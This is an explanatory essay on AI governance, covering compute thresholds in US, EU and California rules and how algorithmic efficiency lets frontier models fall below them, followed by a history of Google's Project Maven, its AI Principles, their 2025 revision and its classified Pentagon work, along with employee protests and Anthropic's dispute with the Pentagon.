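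Amodei and Hernandez wanted policymakers to start work on safety and malicious use before the technology arrived, but they did not propose any restrictions. In the 2019 addendum, OpenAI added only that governments should consider more funding for academic AI research, because some of it was becoming so expensive. Clark had asked Congress for something similar.

"AI and Compute" contributed a practical way to estimate a model's training compute from public information. Sevilla and colleagues used the same techniques wherever developers had not published a figure. Sastry and Heim, who had each worked on one of these follow-ups, then led a 2024 paper on governing AI through compute. It argued that compute is unusually easy to regulate. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. Governments can withhold chips from someone, whereas algorithms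 and data are easy to copy. Compute can also be measured by counting operations. The supply chain is concentrated, since Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML sells the most advanced machines for printing their circuits.

The United States used that concentration in October 2022, when it restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The rules applied to chips that exceeded limits on both calculating speed and the speed of data transfer between chips. Nvidia responded with a version for China that calculated just as fast but transferred data more slowly, and a year later the government rewrote the rules to cover it. Export controls of this kind limit how much compute a country can buy, but governments turned to compute thresholds to identify which models need regulators' attention.

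| Rule | Threshold in training operations | What it requires above the threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reporting training plans and safety test results to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Evaluating the model, reducing serious risks and reporting incidents | In force |
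| California's SB 53 | 10^26, including later fine-tuning | Transparency reports and incident reports, plus a safety framework from developers with over $500 million in revenue | In force |

Legislators chose these thresholds to cover the largest models while exempting universities and small companies, not because models become dangerous at those points. In the EU, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", but the developer can contest this, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold. Under SB 53, a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations is not a "frontier model", however capable it is.

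### Frontier models under the threshold

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. The disclosure accompanied *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in which Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, discussed how labs could measure their progress in order to slow it. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes the detail that many models took "considerably less" and reports that the count includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn from rewards. A reply there points out that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more than 10^26 operations.

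Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated Claude's training compute (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). This is also a reason to be cautious about the estimate for Grok 4. Labs usually keep these figures secret, so researchers still rely on assumptions like those Amodei and Hernandez made in 2018, but with much less published detail to work from.

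Anthropic had plenty of compute. Josh You (2026), in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. OpenAI's chip-counting method can be reversed to give a rough cost for a training run of 10^26 operations. On Nvidia H100 chips, at 40% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $140 million, or 1.4% of Anthropic's spending for the quarter. The rest went on work such as serving customers, running experiments and training other models. In 2018 the size of a lab's largest run was a reasonable measure of its strength, but now it leaves out nearly all of the lab's computing.

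McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and expected progress to speed up as AI does more of the research. As algorithms improve, more capable models fall below a fixed threshold. For example, if developers need a third as much compute each year to reach a given ability, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take 10^25 in about two years. Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25. McCandlish expected this to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because Anthropic believes its training is more efficient than theirs. The proposal is worth adopting, but at that rate it would make up for only about two years of algorithmic progress.

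The disclosure is also bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large groups of chips, as backslashN argues. Completing 10^26 operations in a hundred days takes about 29,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, and 10^25 takes about 2,900. Inspectors would find it much harder to locate every site of the smaller size.

Kaplan was responding to a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for labs to set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Unlike a count of operations, loss reflects improvements in algorithms, but it does not capture what a model learns from reinforcement learning, including much of its skill at coding and science. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs also publish how they divide their compute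 among uses, which would help cover the compute that thresholds miss.

Compute still has one advantage over loss and tests of ability, because a developer can estimate it before training begins. A compute threshold is therefore a sensible way to decide which developers must give notice of a training run, but a bad way to decide which finished models are safe enough to ignore. SB 53 also uses a threshold partly for this second purpose.

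## Project Maven and Google's AI Principles: from employee protest to written limits, and their removal

In spring 2018, thousands of Google employees objected to the US Defense Department using the company's AI on drone video. Their objection was to a customer's use of AI, which a compute threshold doesn't cover because it applies only to training. Google agreed to leave Project Maven and put written limits on its military work. It dropped the most specific of those limits in February 2025 and now supplies AI for classified military networks.

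### What Google supplied

The Defense Department set up Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording more video than its analysts could watch. Gizmodo's *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* (2018) quotes Greg Allen, co-author of a report on military AI, who wrote that before Maven "nobody in the department had a clue" how to buy and use AI. Live Science's *Google Wants to Make Military Spy Drones Even Smarter* reports that the project was also known as the Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Function Team, and that the department openly described its aim as winning wars with algorithms.

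To build this kind of object recognition, people mark the vehicles, buildings and people in a large number of video frames, and developers train a neural network on the marked frames. The network then marks objects in new footage for an analyst to check. Over many hours of video, the marks can also show where someone has been. Geographical Imaginations' *Google eyes* quotes Gizmodo's report that Maven let the department track individuals as they came and went from different locations.

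Google signed its contract in September 2017. It said it was providing interfaces to TensorFlow, its free software for building neural networks, for use on unclassified data. A spokesman quoted in eWeek's *Google Putting AI Technology to Work Evaluating Military Drone Images* said the technology "flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive uses only". Anyone could download TensorFlow, so the Defense Department was presumably paying for Google's engineers and computers.

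Diane Greene, the head of Google Cloud, defended the contract in similar terms. In *Incorporating Google’s AI Principles into Google Cloud* (Greene, 2018), she described the work as "low-res object identification" and wrote that "saving lives was the overarching intent". She did not say whose lives it would save or how. Better labels might prevent a strike on the wrong vehicle or help troops detect an ambush, but they might also make it easier to carry out more strikes.

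### From the leak to the AI Principles

Gizmodo revealed the contract on 6 March 2018, after posts from an internal Google mailing list leaked. By 4 April more than 3,100 employees, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive. *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) reported that the letter demanded that Google pull out of Maven and announce a policy that it would not "ever build warfare technology". Greene had assured staff that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. The signatories replied that the military, once it had the technology, could easily use it to help with those tasks.

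In May the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, published an open letter that more than a thousand researchers signed. The signatories supported the employees and asked Google not to put the personal data it collects to military use. By then the petition had about 4,000 signatures, and at least 12 employees resigned over Maven, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*.

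On Friday 1 June Google told staff that it would not renew the contract, and on 7 June it published the AI Principles. The employees got only part of what they had asked for. Greene wrote that Google Cloud "honors its contracts", so the work continued until the contract expired in March 2019. The employees had also asked Google to promise never to build warfare technology, but it promised only not to build weapons, which is a much narrower commitment.

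### Why Google gave way

AI specialists were scarce in 2018 and could easily find work elsewhere, so a threat to resign was credible. Google's staff could also organise through the company's mailing lists and internal social network. And the contract was worth only a few million dollars, although The Verge reported that it was partly a tryout for a Pentagon contract worth an estimated $10 billion.

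Greene gave a different account of the AI Principles, writing that Google had seen the need for them when it first considered the contract. This account has some support, since Google said in March, before the letter became public, that it was working on policies and safeguards. But it had signed the contract without them. The decision not to renew the contract is harder to explain without the protest. According to *Google's new principles on AI need to be better* (Mcgregor and Ng, 2018), a Google spokesperson reportedly said that the backlash had been "terrible for the company".

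The effect lasted until at least October 2018, when Google dropped out of the bidding for the $10 billion contract, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its AI Principles. It also said it lacked some of the required government certifications, so the principles may not have been decisive.

Robert Work, who had launched Maven as deputy defence secretary, argued in June 2018 that the employees worried about AI taking lives without asking whether it might save American or allied troops. He also pointed out that Google was opening an AI centre in China, where he expected its research to reach the Chinese military. His argument about saving lives is serious, but it depends on how the military uses the technology, which Google's employees could neither see nor control.

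The protest did not stop Maven. Palantir, a data analysis company, took over the work, and the Pentagon has since made Maven a core military system with multi-year funding. In 2025, the Pentagon set a ceiling of about $1.3 billion for Palantir's Maven contract. The Next Web puts Palantir's Maven investment at $13 billion, which may be a mistake because it is ten times that ceiling.

### Seven objectives and four exclusions

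Google promised to assess its AI applications against seven objectives. The first six were that applications should be socially beneficial, avoid unfair bias, be safe, be accountable to people, protect privacy and meet high scientific standards. Under the seventh, Google would try to limit harmful uses of its technology. It would consider a technology's primary purpose, how easily someone could adapt it to a harmful use, whether it was generally available, how large its impact would be, and whether Google was building a custom tool or selling a general one.

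The four exclusions were supposed to be stricter, since Google listed them as applications it "will not pursue". They differ a good deal in how much they rule out:

- **Overall harm.** Google excluded technologies likely to cause overall harm, but added that where there was a material risk it would proceed if the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. This is a cost-benefit test that Google applies to itself.
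- **Weapons.** It excluded weapons, and anything else if its "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people".
- **Surveillance.** It excluded technologies that gather or use information for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Other surveillance was allowed.
- **International law.** It excluded technologies whose purpose goes against "widely accepted principles" of international law and human rights.

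Google also said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue, and would look for more such work.

### Whether the weapons exclusion covered Maven

Suppose Google trains a network to label trucks in drone video. A rescue team could use the labels to find flood survivors, and an air force could use the same labels to choose what to bomb. If "principal purpose" refers to the network, its purpose is to label trucks and the exclusion does not apply. If it refers to the military operation, whether the exclusion applies depends on the mission.

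A strike team that relies on the software's label for a truck has had help in injuring someone. Google could argue that this help does not "directly facilitate" the injury, because an analyst checks the label, an officer decides whether the truck is a legitimate target, and somebody else fires. The argument would be much weaker if the software sent the truck's coordinates straight to a weapon.

Google could probably have done its Maven work without breaking the weapons exclusion as written. Greene apparently thought so too. On the day the principles came out, she wrote that Google would fulfil the rest of the contract in a way "consistent with our AI principles".

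Later events support the employees' objection that Google could not know what the technology would be used for. In February 2024 the chief technology officer of US Central Command told Bloomberg that object recognition, including Maven, had helped to narrow down targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. Google had left the project five years earlier, and the software had changed since then.

### What critics and Import AI made of the principles

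A critic of Maven welcomed the principles in a blog post, *Google's New AI Principles Are a Model for the World* (2018). The Next Web's *Google's principles for developing AI aren't good enough* (2018) called them a "broad (and useless) policy" and criticized Google for writing its rules after doing the work.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, found much of Google's AI Principles promising and recommended that other companies consider something similar. But it criticized Google for not committing to independent review, which left the public to rely on secret internal processes. EFF also pointed out that nobody had settled how key principles of international law apply to AI, and that many countries routinely spy on people in nearly all the others. Google's promise to respect accepted norms of surveillance might therefore rule out very little. EFF thought Google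 would do better to avoid building AI surveillance systems altogether.

Google does not appear to have answered EFF directly. In March 2019 it announced an outside advisory council, which could have provided some scrutiny, but dissolved it nine days later after employees objected to a member. Google has published a yearly report on responsible AI since 2019, but writes the report itself. Like the OpenAI Charter, the AI Principles gave no outsider the power to decide whether the company had followed them.

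Import AI first mentioned Maven that quarter in #96, almost eight weeks after the employees' letter became public. Maven was an example in a policy item about Amazon's face recognition software, where Clark observed that many powerful AI companies have "implicit ideological stances" that differ from those of some of their public customers. In #97 he reported Google's decision not to renew the contract, and suggested that direct military uses might turn out to be one of the easier ethical dilemmas, because AI has so many dual uses. He also wondered how much influence Google could have on American standards for military AI, now that the Defense Department would see the company as "deeply partisan".

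Clark wrote the item on the AI Principles in #98 himself. He found the exclusions notable because it was "rare for a public company to place such restrictions on itself so abruptly". That was fair, but he made the restrictions look stronger than they were by listing the overall-harm exclusion without its cost-benefit test and leaving out Google's promise to continue working with the military.

### The revision of February 2025

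In February 2025, Google replaced its list of objectives and exclusions with three broad tenets: bold innovation, responsible development and collaborative progress. The table shows what happened to each exclusion.

| Excluded in 2018 | After February 2025 |
|---|---|
| Technology likely to cause overall harm | Google still weighs benefits against risks |
| Weapons and technology for injuring people | Removed |
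| Surveillance that violates accepted norms | Removed |
| Purposes contrary to international law and human rights | Google says its work will "stay consistent" with them |

James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave the reasons for the change in Google's *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that governments and standards bodies had published their own frameworks. They also described a global competition for AI leadership, in which they believed democracies should lead, and said that companies and governments that shared democratic values should therefore work together on AI that "supports national security". They did not mention dropping the exclusions. Jersey Evening Post (2025) set out the old wording beside the new, which promises "appropriate human oversight" and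 due diligence.

The argument about general-purpose technology has some force. The principal purpose of a chatbot like Google's Gemini is not to injure people, so the weapons exclusion would have been hard to apply to it. But Google could have rewritten the exclusion to cover uses instead of removing it. The surveillance exclusion was easier to apply to a general model, because it covered any technology that uses information for surveillance that violates international norms. Competition with China may justify more defence work, but it does not explain why Google could no longer promise to respect those norms.

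### Classified work and a weaker protest

Google had been returning to defence work since well before the revision. In December 2022, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle won shares of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Biddle (2026) obtained the paperwork through a lawsuit and reported in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the companies had agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage", for uses including warfighting and intelligence. By March 2026 Google was offering Gemini agents to the Pentagon's three million staff for unclassified tasks such as summarising meetings.

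The next step was classified work, and on 27 April more than 580 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked Pichai to refuse it. Classified networks are not connected to Google's own systems, so the company cannot see what the military asks its models or does with the answers. The signatories argued that refusing all classified work was therefore the only guarantee against harmful uses.

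Google signed anyway that week, allowing the Pentagon to use its models for any lawful government purpose. The contract states that the AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but according to legal experts in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), this creates no enforceable obligation. Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI says it kept "full discretion" over its own, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). Google reportedly has no right to veto lawful operational decisions. Reuters, in a report carried by The Jerusalem Post, could not verify that clause, but Alex Turner, then a DeepMind researcher who had spent two months opposing the deal, said publicly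 that Google had confirmed it.

Google told 9to5Google that it was proud to support national security and remained committed to the consensus against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without human oversight. It still turns down some work. Tom's Hardware reports that in February, after an internal ethics review, Google left a Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms.

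The letter eventually gathered about a thousand signatures. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had about 85,000 employees in spring 2018 and about 190,000 at the end of 2025, so the share who signed fell from roughly one in twenty in 2018 to one in two hundred. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened tech workers, and that Google had closed many of its internal mailing lists and its internal social network after the 2018 protest. Many staff did not know about the deal. Google could also point out that its competitors had signed similar terms, which made it harder to argue that a refusal would keep the military from getting AI.

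Several people left instead:

- René Mayrhofer, a director who had helped lead security for Android, resigned in June. He told colleagues he hoped that Google's leaders would rediscover their moral compass, according to Stenlund (2026), in *Google-chef lämnar i protest*.
- Turner published his account in July. Turner, in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, describes lobbying Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and proposing a framework of limits that nobody at the company evaluated. He also reports that Hassabis insisted the AI Principles "haven't changed".
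- Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer, resigned in October over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports that she had stopped working the day after Google announced the classified deal, using sick leave and holiday.
- Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind researcher, left the same month. He told the BBC that Google seemed to know little about how the Pentagon was using its AI, according to 王 (2026), in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*.

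Google told the BBC that it reviews all such contracts under its AI Principles and protects staff from retaliation when they raise concerns. None of these departures appears to have changed the contract.

### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic already had one of the July 2025 contracts and did not object to military work in general. But the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes", and Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered the military and its contractors to stop using the company's products within six months. OpenAI signed its own deal hours later. Nolan reports that Anthropic has challenged the label in court. By May, eight other companies had agreed to put AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use", according to *Classified Networks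 AI Agreements*, an announcement by the War Department (the new name for the Defense Department).

The Pentagon argues that companies should not dictate how the military uses their products in wartime. It also argues that American leadership in AI is essential to national security, and that this depends on developers "that enable the full and effective use of their capabilities". It signed with several companies partly to avoid depending on any one of them. The democratic argument for its position is good, since voters can remove a government but not the board of an AI company. The weakness is that "lawful" permits a great deal. Legal experts told Nolan that American agencies can buy personal data from brokers and have AI combine it, which in practice amounts to mass surveillance. Outsiders are also unlikely to find out whether a use on a classified network is lawful.

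Clark's prediction about Google was wrong in the long run, because the Pentagon now trusts Google with classified work. The Pentagon has instead shut out Anthropic, the AI company Clark co-founded. In 2018 Google could set limits in writing and keep working with the Pentagon. After what happened to Anthropic, a company that insists on its limits has to expect much heavier losses.
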